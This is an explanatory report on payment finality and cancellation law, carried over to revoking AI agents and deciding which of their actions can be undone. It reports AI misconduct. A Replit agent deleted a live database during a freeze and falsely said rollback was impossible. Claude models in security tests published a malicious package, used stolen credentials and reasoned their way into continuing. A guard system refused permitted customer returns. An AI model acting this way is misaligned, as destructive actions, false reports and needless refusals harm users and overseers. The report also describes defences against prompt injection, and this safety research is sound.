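Neither the Directive nor the proposal covers an AI agent that loses its authority. An agent acting for a customer is not a participant in the payment system, and revoking its access does not make anyone insolvent. But the problem is similar, because when somebody stops the agent, some of its actions are in progress and other people may already be relying on them.

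Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to order stock. It revokes the agent's credentials at 14:05, after the agent has placed one order with a supplier at 14:00. Another order gets through at 14:10. The supplier plays the part of the system operator, and each order enters when the supplier's system records it. A rule modelled on Article 3 would give these results:

| Order entered | What the supplier knew when the order became irrevocable | Result |
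|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Makes no difference | The order stands, unless the supplier's rules still allow cancellation |
| 14:10 | It knew, or should have known, about the revocation | The order has no protection |
| 14:10 | It neither knew nor should have known, and carried out the order within the time limit | The order stands |
| 14:10 | It neither knew nor should have known, but carried out the order after the time limit | The order has no protection |

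The revocation at 14:05 does not by itself cancel the 14:00 order. If the supplier allows cancellations for an hour, the wholesaler can cancel, just as it could if the agent were still running. If the supplier treats orders as irrevocable once it has packed the goods, and it packed them at 14:03, the wholesaler has to ask for a return.

An order can get through at 14:10 because revoking a credential doesn't always disable it immediately. Many services accept signed access tokens that they can check without contacting the issuer. A token issued at 13:58 and valid for 15 minutes may work until 14:13 unless the service also checks whether it has been revoked. The agent may also have passed a task to a second agent with its own credentials, or scheduled an action to run later.

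Much would therefore depend on what the supplier should have known. If it issued the credentials itself, it could hardly claim not to know that they had been revoked in its own system. If another company issued them, the supplier might have been able to check their status before acting. It seems reasonable to skip that check for a box of printer paper, but not for a large transfer or the deletion of a database. A rule for agents could require a fresh check before any action that is above a certain value or that nobody can undo.

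US commercial law has a rule for bank payments that is closer to this case than bankruptcy law is. A sender's death or legal incapacity revokes a payment order only if the bank knows of the death or of a court's ruling of incapacity, and has a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. The Directive makes no allowance for reaction time. A service carrying out an agent's instructions might need one, since a notice that arrives half a second before an action may be too late to stop it.

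The time limit would also need adapting. Payment systems have business days, but many online services run continuously. Without some other limit, a supplier that missed the revocation could keep accepting the agent's orders for weeks. The limit could be a few minutes for a service that can check credentials instantly, and longer for one that receives updates in batches.

If the wholesaler revokes the agent's credentials without questioning its earlier decisions, or shuts the agent down, for instance to replace it with a newer model, the 14:00 order is still as valid as before. The problem is the work the agent left unfinished. If an agent is stopped after booking a flight at 14:00 but before booking a hotel at 14:10, its principal has a valid ticket but no hotel booking. A finality rule can settle the status of each booking, but somebody still has to find out what was in progress and decide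 whether to finish arranging the trip or cancel it.

### A compromise that nobody noticed

The comparison with bankruptcy is weakest when the wholesaler discovers at 14:05 that an attacker has taken control of the agent. In a bankruptcy, a court independent of the parties makes its decision at a definite time and officially records it. The attacker may have taken control at 13:20, or three weeks earlier, and investigators may never establish when.

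The two cases also differ in whether the order was genuine. Bank A's 14:00 order was genuine and the bank was still entitled to give it, which its bankruptcy five minutes later did not change. If an attacker had controlled the agent since 13:20, the wholesaler never wanted the 14:00 order. Article 3 determines whether an order survives the sender's insolvency, and was not designed to determine whether the order was genuine.

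The wholesaler might want its revocation to apply retroactively from 13:20. That would recreate the zero-hour rule in a less predictable form, because the rule applied from midnight for everyone, whereas the start of a compromise would depend on an investigation, probably by the party that wanted to escape the order. Like the hotel in the earlier example, the supplier could not tell a genuine problem from a change of mind, so it would have to treat every order from an agent as provisional, however long ago it was placed.

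Recording two times would be better. The standard format for lists of revoked digital certificates already has a revocation date and an optional "invalidity date", which can be earlier and gives the date when the owner knows or suspects the key compromise happened. For agents, the time at which the revocation became available to other parties could determine which orders stand. The principal could use the suspected start of the compromise to identify which actions to investigate, without automatically cancelling any of them.

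The approach in recital 13 could then apply to the orders in between. The 14:00 order would stand in the supplier's system, but the wholesaler could still bring any legal claim it had against the attacker or a supplier that took part in the fraud. An honest supplier that had already shipped the goods would not have to reverse the sale merely because the wholesaler's security had failed.

Such protection is less necessary where nobody else relied on the action, as with the PocketOS database. If the attacker used the agent to change the wholesaler's own files at 14:00, the storage company could restore the versions from before 13:20, or from the previous week. Nobody would need to know exactly when the compromise happened, as long as the wholesaler was willing to lose the legitimate changes made since the restored version.

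## How long can a sender take a payment back?

People usually want a payment back because they typed the wrong amount, paid a bill twice or believed a fraudster, not because of a bankruptcy. Their chances of getting it back depend largely on the type of payment. Some senders have months to object, while others lose the right to cancel as soon as they submit the payment.

### What a cut-off time does

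A cut-off time is the hour after which a system no longer accepts or cancels instructions for that day's settlement. After that, the operator knows which payments belong to the day and gives them all the same value date. In a netting system, the operator can then calculate the balances without a late cancellation changing them.

Banks also set cut-offs for their own customers. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), the payments law usually known as PSD2, a bank may set a cut-off near the end of the business day and treat later orders as received on the next business day. Suppose Bank A's cut-off is 17:00 and Anna orders her payment of 100 at 17:30 on a Friday. The order counts as received on Monday, so Bank A may not debit her account before then and has until the end of Tuesday to get the money to Bank B. If she had sent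 the order at 16:55, the deadline would have been Monday. On a literal reading of PSD2, Anna can also cancel the late order over the weekend, because her right to cancel ends only when the bank receives the order.

The US payment system Fedwire opens at 9pm Eastern time the day before each business day and closes at 7pm, Monday to Friday, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). A sender usually loses the right to cancel a payment long before 7pm, so the closing time mainly determines which date the payment carries.

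The cut-off matters more in a batch system. Wages paid through Bacs have a cut-off of 10:30pm on the first day of the cycle. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's National Settlement Service settles the net balances of private clearing houses for cheques and batch payments. It closes at 6:30pm, half an hour before Fedwire.

The Federal Reserve Board (2025) expects to extend both services to six days a week, Sunday to Friday, including weekday holidays, starting in 2028 or 2029. If each business day still opens the evening before, Fedwire's weekend closure will shrink from 50 hours to 26.

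Instant payment systems never close, and the EU's next payments law would exempt instant euro transfers from the rule on cut-off times (Council of the European Union, *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations*, 2026). The law is not yet in force. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the member states' governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament scheduled its final vote for 14 December.

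### Cancelling a bank transfer

American states regulate wire transfers through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) sets out New York's version of the cancellation rule, which depends almost entirely on whether a bank has accepted the order. Anna's bank normally accepts by sending its own order to the next bank, and Ben's bank normally accepts by receiving the money or paying Ben.

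Anna can cancel without Bank A's consent or giving a reason until the bank accepts the order. Her notice must reach the bank in time for it to act. If they have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must also pass it unless the bank waives this requirement. The procedure makes it harder for a stranger to cancel a genuine payment. An order the bank never accepts lapses at the end of the fifth business day after it was due.

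Once Bank A has accepted Anna's order, she can cancel it only if Bank A agrees or the payment system's rules allow cancellation without its agreement. Bank A must also cancel the order it sent onwards. Once Ben's bank has accepted, a cancellation works only if the order was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much, or paid someone who was not entitled to the money. If Anna just regrets her purchase, the banks cannot cancel the transfer even if they all agree to, and no payment system rule can let them. They would have to send a new payment instead.

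When an accepted order is cancelled, nobody keeps any legal right or obligation based on the acceptance. But if Ben already has the money, someone must still collect it and send it back. That may be impossible, because his bank can recover it from him only as far as the law on mistake and restitution allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Anna must pay Bank A's losses and expenses, including legal fees, even if the attempt to cancel fails.

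The right to cancel ends earlier for European customers. Under PSD2, Anna cannot revoke an order once Bank A has received it, even if the bank has not yet acted on it. After that she needs the bank's agreement, and the bank may charge a fee if her contract provides for one. Britain has kept this rule in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, and the EU's new law repeats it. Anna therefore has no right to make Bank A withdraw a queued CHAPS payment, although the bank can do so on its own.

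She has longer to cancel if the payment is scheduled for a future date. She can cancel a transfer scheduled for the 15th until the end of the previous business day, and the same deadline applies to a direct debit, in which the payee collects the money. She has less time if she uses a payment initiation service, a firm that starts transfers from a customer's bank account. Her right to cancel then ends when she gives that firm her consent, which may be before Bank A receives the order. Cancelling after that also requires Ben's agreement.

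If Anna enters the wrong account number, Bank A has still carried out the order correctly under PSD2. Bank A must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the other bank must cooperate. If they fail, Bank A must give Anna, on request, the information it has that would help her sue the recipient. Any recovered money comes back as a new payment.

### Returns, chargebacks and instant payments

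Other kinds of payment can be reversed for much longer, mostly because the payee starts them. A firm that can withdraw money from someone's account might take too much or take it without permission, and the account holder may not notice until the next statement.

The US automated clearing house (ACH) network carries batches of credits, such as wages, and debits, such as utility bills. A bank normally has two banking days after settlement to return a debit it cannot honour, perhaps because the account is empty. If a consumer says a debit was unauthorised, the bank has about 60 days to return it, but for a business account it usually has only the two days.

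An employer that sends wages through the ACH can reverse a payment within five banking days, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, recipient or date. The reversal is a debit to the employee's account. If the employee has already spent the money, the employee's bank may return the debit unpaid.

European payers can get a direct debit refunded within eight weeks of the money leaving their account, without giving a reason. Under the new law, they will also have up to 18 months after the debit to report an unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment, provided they do so promptly after discovering it.

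In a chargeback, a cardholder's bank reclaims money from the merchant's side. The deadline depends on the network and the complaint, but is commonly 120 days. If goods never arrive, the period can start on the expected delivery date, so the deadline may be much more than 120 days after the purchase. The merchant can contest the claim. ACH returns and chargebacks are both compensating actions, so the original settlement stands.

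Card payments also have a pending state. A hotel may ask the guest's bank to put a hold on money before anyone knows the final bill. If the hotel releases the hold, no money has moved, so nobody needs a refund. Under the EU's new law, a bank may block the money only if the customer has agreed to the exact amount, and must release it as soon as it learns the final price.

The sender of an instant payment normally has no right to take the money back. This applies to FedNow and RTP in the US and to instant transfers in euros. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving side usually has to agree to return it in a new payment.

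| Payment | Time to cancel or reverse | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| US wire transfer | Until the bank accepts it; later only with the bank's agreement or under a system rule, and on narrower grounds once the payee's bank has accepted | Cancelled; if a bank had already accepted it, the law treats the acceptance as void |
| EU or UK bank transfer | Until the payer's bank receives it, or the business day before if scheduled | Cancelled in time, it never happens; later, a new payment returns the money |
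| EU direct debit | Until the business day before; refund for eight weeks afterwards | A refund offsets it |
| US ACH debit | Usually two banking days; about 60 days if a consumer did not authorise it | A return offsets it |
| US ACH credit sent in error | Five banking days, for listed errors | A reversing debit offsets it, if the money is there |
| Card purchase | Commonly 120 days, for listed complaints | A chargeback offsets it |
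| Instant payment | No general right after sending | It stands, and the recipient may send a new payment |

### Checks before the money leaves

A slow payment gives people time to notice a mistake, even if nobody designed the delay for that purpose. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026), on the payments executive Vladyslav Kolodistyi's view of instant payouts, warns that controls that implicitly depended on slow settlement stop working. Legislators have responded by requiring banks to check more before they send the money.

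Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account before sending a euro transfer. If the names do not match, the bank warns the payer, who can still go ahead. The Bank of Portugal's service ran the check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The new law extends the check to nearly all credit transfers and entitles payers to a refund if their bank makes an error in the check and the payment is misdirected. This part applies 27 months after the law enters into force, and most of the rest applies after 21 months (PwC Legal, 2026).

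A name check can catch a mistyped account number or a fraudster who gives a false name, but it can't detect a bill for the wrong amount or a scam in which the victim knows whose account the money is going to and believes a lie about what the payment is for.

The new law therefore also requires banks to suspend a transfer if they have objective reasons to suspect fraud, and an unusual payment is not enough by itself. For an ordinary transfer, the bank has to try to contact the customer within the normal processing time, which ends on the next business day. For an instant transfer, the bank doesn't have to consult the customer, but it must give notice of any refusal within ten seconds of receiving the order, so in practice software will have to make the decision.

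Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days, even if it would normally arrive within seconds. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank needs reasonable grounds, based on facts rather than speculation, to suspect that somebody other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

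Suppose Anna orders a payment on Monday morning. Bank A must find its grounds for suspicion by the end of Tuesday, and must normally tell her by then that it is holding the payment and why. It then has until the end of Friday to ask her, the police or the receiving bank about the payment. If it satisfies itself on Wednesday that the payment is genuine, it must send the money then. During the hold, the money stays in Anna's account and earns any interest due, but she cannot spend it.

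Bank A must cover any interest or late fees that Anna incurs because of the delay, but not wider losses, such as an investment she missed. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts, so it excludes card purchases. Larger businesses can agree with their banks that it won't apply to them.

The British hold lengthens the pending state before settlement, only for payments that look suspicious, and leaves the finality point unchanged. Banks also wanted to use the time to talk customers out of paying, because a victim who still trusts the fraudster may go to another bank. The Financial Conduct Authority confirmed that banks may use the hold this way.

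### Less fraud, and an unknown number of delays

In Britain, losses on Faster Payments from authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money, fell by about 21% after banks had to start reimbursing victims, according to an independent evaluation reported by Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Victims made 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, the Financial Conduct Authority and Payment Systems Regulator reported.

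It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from delaying payments. The duty to reimburse began on 7 October 2024, just over three weeks before the power to delay, so comparing losses before and after cannot separate their effects. Frontier Economics, which presented the evaluation's findings, appears to have treated the delay legislation as outside its scope. The two measures probably also reinforce each other, because a bank that must repay a victim has a stronger reason to stop the payment.

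When a scam victim is reimbursed, the transfer to the fraudster still stands, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost of paying the victim. In the policy's first ten months, victims got back 88% of the money they had lost to scams it covered, and firms closed 83% of claims within five business days. The Payment Systems Regulator put the total reimbursed at £243 million by the end of 2025.

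There is much less evidence on how many legitimate payments banks have delayed. The Financial Conduct Authority told firms to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through. It planned to collect this information through ordinary supervision at first and consult on permanent reporting later. Without these figures, nobody can tell how many legitimate payments banks delayed for each fraud they stopped.

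In some of the 23 written responses to the consultation on the guidance, firms objected to a draft list of risk factors, partly because banks might delay any payment that matched one of them. Other respondents wanted to keep the list to protect legitimate payments. The Financial Conduct Authority dropped the list and told banks to judge each payment on its circumstances.

Others worried about shops that take payment by bank transfer. If the money is delayed, a shop may assume that the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the payment days later. The firm that initiated the payment could not cancel it in the meantime, and the regulator said it had no power to change that. It also decided not to require banks to tell these firms about a delay. A pending state can therefore leave the recipient uncertain unless somebody tells them about it.

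### More time for some senders than others

Payment systems and legislators usually make the right to reverse a payment depend on who sent it and why. ACH rules give a consumer about 60 days to dispute a debit but a business only two days. Article 4A allows a late cancellation for a duplicate payment but not for a change of mind, and stock exchanges cancel some plainly erroneous trades. The amount can matter too. The EU's new law requires banks to reject any order that exceeds a maximum the customer has set for each payment or period.

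These distinctions let a system keep most payments quick while protecting the people and situations most likely to need it, but they work only if somebody can tell the cases apart in time. The less time there is to take a payment back, the more has to be checked beforehand. A card network can let a purchase through on limited evidence because the cardholder has months to complain. A bank sending an instant payment has only seconds, so it has to check the name, apply the spending limit and screen for fraud before the money leaves.

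Under the EU's new law, if a customer raises a spending limit online or by phone, the increase takes effect after four hours by default. Payments within the old limit can still go through immediately. Customers can shorten the delay or turn it off, but that change is also subject to the existing delay. A fraudster who has talked someone into raising a limit therefore cannot empty the account straight away.

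The same approach could work for an AI agent with permission to spend. Its principal could let it make small payments immediately but impose a wait on any increase in its spending limit, since an attacker or a confused agent could do the most damage with a higher limit. The wait would help only if a person found out about the increase in time to stop it. Under the EU rule, the bank must notify the customer as soon as somebody requests a higher limit. If the agent handles its principal's messages, that notice would need to go somewhere the agent cannot delete or answer it.

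## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

A mistaken payment is unusually easy to repair because money is interchangeable. If Anna pays Ben 100 by mistake, he can send back any 100, and interest can make up for a delay. So a refund usually works as a substitute for cancelling the transfer.

Many of an agent's other actions have no such substitute. If an agent emails a list of clients to the wrong company, the company can delete the email, but anyone who has read it still knows the names. A deleted photograph is gone unless somebody kept a copy. Even a payment can reveal information that a refund does not take back, such as what Anna wrote in the reference field.

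An early finality point is therefore riskier for some actions than for others. Whoever chooses the finality point first needs to know what could still be repaired afterwards.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how far they can be reversed, and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
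|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database record | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back as it was | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove but which may leave a trace | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
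| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending confidential text to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

If a tool call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. A call that the researchers' software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes cover only what happens when the tool works as intended.

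An AI agent can undo an action exactly only if three conditions hold. First, a complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the agent must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. A detailed activity log might contain all the old data without giving the agent a way to restore it. Third, nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the change.

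By these conditions, the deletion of the PocketOS database was probably R3, because the data survived but only Railway could restore it. A deletion from Railway's dashboard would have been R1 for the first 48 hours, while the customer could still cancel it. An action can therefore move into a higher class when a deadline passes. Anna's settled payment would be R3 if she needed Ben's consent to get the money back, but a purchase from a shop that accepts returns for a fixed fee would be R2.

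A business can also lower an action's class by preparing for it. If its software saves a copy of a file before the agent edits it, the edit can become R1. The software must confirm the copy before the edit, and if copying fails, the edit keeps its original class. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because it doesn't undo what other people have learned.

### Labels for 536 tools

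Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent's software call tools on servers run by different companies. The tools might edit a file, search a database or issue a refund. A server can attach hints to each tool indicating whether it only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems.

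The project's guide to these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026), sets cautious defaults. If a tool has no hints, software should assume that it can make changes, may be destructive and interacts with external systems. Software should rely on hints only when they come from a trusted server, because a tool may not behave as its hints describe.

None of the hints indicates whether anyone can undo the result. An early draft of the guide, on the MCP Blog (2026), described a possible "reversibleHint" that would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

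Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry that gives a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Share of tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 62.1% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 5.8% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3.4% | 18 |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 7.3% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21.5% | 115 |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, more than half are in R4. The labels are drafts written with AI help. The figures count tools rather than how often agents use them, so they don't show that a fifth of agents' actions are irreversible. Each label is based on the broadest thing a tool can do, so a particular call may be less serious.

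The researchers could compare their labels with MCP's hints for 481 tools. When they converted the hints into classes, 118 tools had a different class from the one in the registry. The hints were more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. Ten tools had read-only hints but were classed as irreversible in the registry. If an agent needed approval for anything classed R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether it needed approval for 61 tools. The registry is itself a draft, so this comparison cannot establish which was right.

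Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and reached a rating for 148. Of these, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review moved 30 of the 31 tools labelled R1 ("restorable") into a higher class. One source of disagreement was whether to count side effects such as automatic notifications. If changing a shared document also emails everyone who follows it, restoring the text does not recall the emails. Under the registry's rules, the rating depends mainly on the document, but a reviewer could reasonably count the emails too.

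The 50.7% match is not a measure of accuracy, because Sufi, one of the two authors, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, and no second reviewer submitted ratings. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, the classes with the lowest agreement, so weighting the results to reflect the whole registry would raise the match to roughly 74%. Even so, the review suggests that "restorable" is the hardest label to justify. It is also the most consequential, because it lets an agent change something without asking.

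### Would the classes have caught an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi applied software using these classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the software would make an agent pause. In 949 of the runs, a public benchmark had planted hostile instructions in material the agent might read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight or handling a retail order.

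The researchers compared a simple rule, which requires approval whenever a tool writes something, with a guard that uses the classes and tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The guard would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule would have done so in 18. Across the 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

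The guard caught all 11 additional cases because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 cases, the same number as the simple rule. The result therefore supports watching for tools that seem only to read but can also send information out. It is much weaker evidence that the five classes themselves stop attacks.

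The researchers also replayed old recordings rather than running the agent again, so the results don't show whether a person would have approved the harmful action or whether the agent would have found another route after a refusal. With the guard in place, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

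Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the supposed remedies worked. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly, but it erased the colleague's work in all eight tests with a later edit.

A more careful method compared the original file, the agent's version and the current version. When the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs, the software removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When they had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged because it could not safely separate the two edits.

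In one database, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and researchers then undid the agent's action by removing the table. This also deleted the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database before the agent started and after the undo would have recorded a complete success, because the two looked the same.

In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work, the command that undoes the latest saved change removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on the disk but was no longer part of the latest recorded version. Another test cast doubt on one of the registry's R1 labels. If the agent saved its work while combining two versions of a project, undoing the save restored the files but lost the record that the combination was still in progress.

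The colleague is in much the same position as Bank B when an operator unwinds Bank A's payments. Restoring the earlier state shifts the harm from the mistake to whoever relied on the later state.

A compensating action can avoid some of this damage. In another database test, the software reversed the agent's change to a row only if nobody had changed that row since. This corrected the agent's mistake and preserved a colleague's change to a different row.

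What can be recovered may also depend on details the agent never sees. When researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, they recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the browsers alone. But a single label for "close tab" would not distinguish closing an empty form from closing one that contains an afternoon's unsaved writing.

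All these tests used small artificial files, databases and forms, which the researchers chose to test particular claims. The later edits came one after another, so nobody tested what happens when two people write at the same time. The results show how a recovery can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

### Can a correction make up for an email?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. In the paper, "idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world. (Programmers usually use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.) The other three classes roughly correspond to R1, R2 and R4. The paper has no separate class for actions that somebody else might be able to reverse, as Railway did when it restored a customer's data.

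The two schemes disagree about some basic examples. Zhai and colleagues call a settled payment irreversible but a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A payments lawyer might object that a refund can often compensate for a settled payment, even though the payment is final.

The disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a repair. Zhai and colleagues count an action as repaired if the result is acceptable under the principal's new instructions. A correction may be adequate if an email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it is useless if the email contained somebody's medical records. So "send email" does not belong in a single class, because the content and the recipient matter as much as the tool.

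Zhai and colleagues use their classes to argue that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its earlier actions are. Suppose a principal asks an agent to arrange an indoor dinner, then decides on an outdoor barbecue. The agent can ignore the restaurant reviews it has read and delete a draft invitation. Cancelling a booking may cost a fee. If the agent has made a payment that won't be refunded, it cannot fully carry out the new plan with the same budget, and neither could a more capable model. The principal could have avoided this cost only by using different tools or delaying the payment.

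The argument follows almost entirely from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on putting real actions in the right classes. Zhai and colleagues also ran tests in which the principal changed the instructions halfway through a task. An agent that went back only as far as the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5, and one that started over scored 3.17, a difference that could be chance. The first agent discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, and the second 11.41. The tools were simulated and already had the correct labels, which real agents may not have.

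### Looking for a way back before acting

An agent's software could search for a way to undo a particular action before allowing it, instead of giving each tool a fixed class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built POLAR, which does this. A person first writes rules describing which actions can reverse or compensate for others. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR uses those rules and the current records to look for a sequence of steps that would undo it.

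Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal keeps the weight that the rule's author gave it, based on their confidence in the rule. A reversal that works only under some condition counts only while that condition holds. A compensating step scores less because it leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions and external side effects score zero.

Suppose a rule for cancelling a booking has a weight of 0.95 and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1. The step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. POLAR gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks any sequence below 0.80, so it would allow this booking. If the loss were 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block it. A single irreversible step would reduce the sequence's score to zero, however easy the other steps were to undo.

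Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse.

Retail results were mostly worse too. GPT-OSS-120B's score, for example, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns of delivered goods 150 times, although customers may be entitled to return them. An irreversible action can still be what someone asked for, so a low reversibility score is a better reason to check with a person than to refuse.

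It is also unclear whether searching for ways to undo actions produced the improvement. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. The airline rules contained none, so the system blocked almost every change. Its gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so blocking nearly every change seemed to help about as much. The researchers never carried out the undo sequences that POLAR found, so the study doesn't show whether they would have worked. The task scores also don't measure how much harm the system prevented.

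Few researchers seem to have tested recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required after the stored information had become corrupted. Retrieving stored information was covered by 269. The survey is not exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so insufficient searching is unlikely to explain the gap.

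### When the agent is wrong about what it can undo

An agent that judges whether its own action is reversible can be wrong about the recovery options, and sometimes about whether its actions affect the real world at all. But it may notice details that a fixed label misses, such as a password in an email.

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database belonged to entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's project and held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and, as he recalled in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later reported that "the rollback did work".

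The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The documentation referred to the development environment, so it may not have made clear whether live data could be restored. Even so, the agent had stated as fact that the data could not be recovered, which a person could disprove by trying a rollback. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that still existed.

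Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing improvements to rollback and separate databases for development and live use. Those changes can protect customers even if the agent still misjudges what it can undo. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that made such a claim.

An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation is more dangerous than one that makes the reverse mistake, because it may treat a harmful action as having no real effect. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

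*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. Removing the package prevented further installations, but the model had already obtained one company's credentials and used them to enter its database. In another incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

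Anthropic's July account gave the models' belief that they were in a simulation as the main explanation. In September, Anthropic revised this view and concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as such evidence in its written reasoning.

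Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge this in its reasoning but remained about as likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. These tests ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. They still show that an agent's stated belief can be wrong and can be a poor predictor of what it will do next.

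Waghmare and Sufi's software determines an action's class by looking up the tool and the details of the call, without using a model. The agent's reasoning at the time therefore doesn't affect the class. If it did, a model that had wrongly concluded it was in a simulation could treat publishing the package as R0. A wrong label would still produce a wrong answer.

The operator of the service that carries out an action can often label it as reversible or irreversible more reliably than the agent can, because the operator knows whether the service keeps backups, for how long, and who can restore them. But Railway's conflicting statements about deletion show that operators can also be wrong. A recent test in which somebody restored the data would be stronger evidence than either the agent's opinion or the service's documentation.

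The agent's judgment could still be useful if it were allowed only to make the rules stricter. An agent that notices a password in an email could move the message from R2 to R4 and ask for approval, but it could not move an action down to R0 because it believes its surroundings are simulated. If an agent reports that deleted data is gone, its principal should still look for a backup.

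## How would an agent's action wait before it becomes final?

An agent's mistake is easiest to correct before the action affects anyone outside the system. Software can allow time for correction by recording an action and delaying it, as Railway's dashboard did with deletions. Most such designs use methods from databases, whose engineers have long had to decide what happens when a task fails halfway.

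Suppose a factory's procurement agent has to order a $40,000 replacement gearbox for a 60 mm shaft. The agent misreads the specification and chooses one for a 50 mm shaft.

### Five states of one order

The order could pass through five states:

| State | The gearbox order | Who can move it on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has drafted it | The factory's purchasing software, after checking it against the agent's mandate |
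| Pending | The software has recorded it but not sent it | A manager or a timer can release it; the factory can cancel it |
| Released | The supplier has it and still accepts cancellations | The factory can cancel it; otherwise the supplier's deadline makes it final |
| Final | The deadline has passed and the order stands | The factory and the supplier can agree on a return |
| Compensated | The supplier has taken the gearbox back and refunded the price, less a fee | Nobody; the order and the return both stay in the record |

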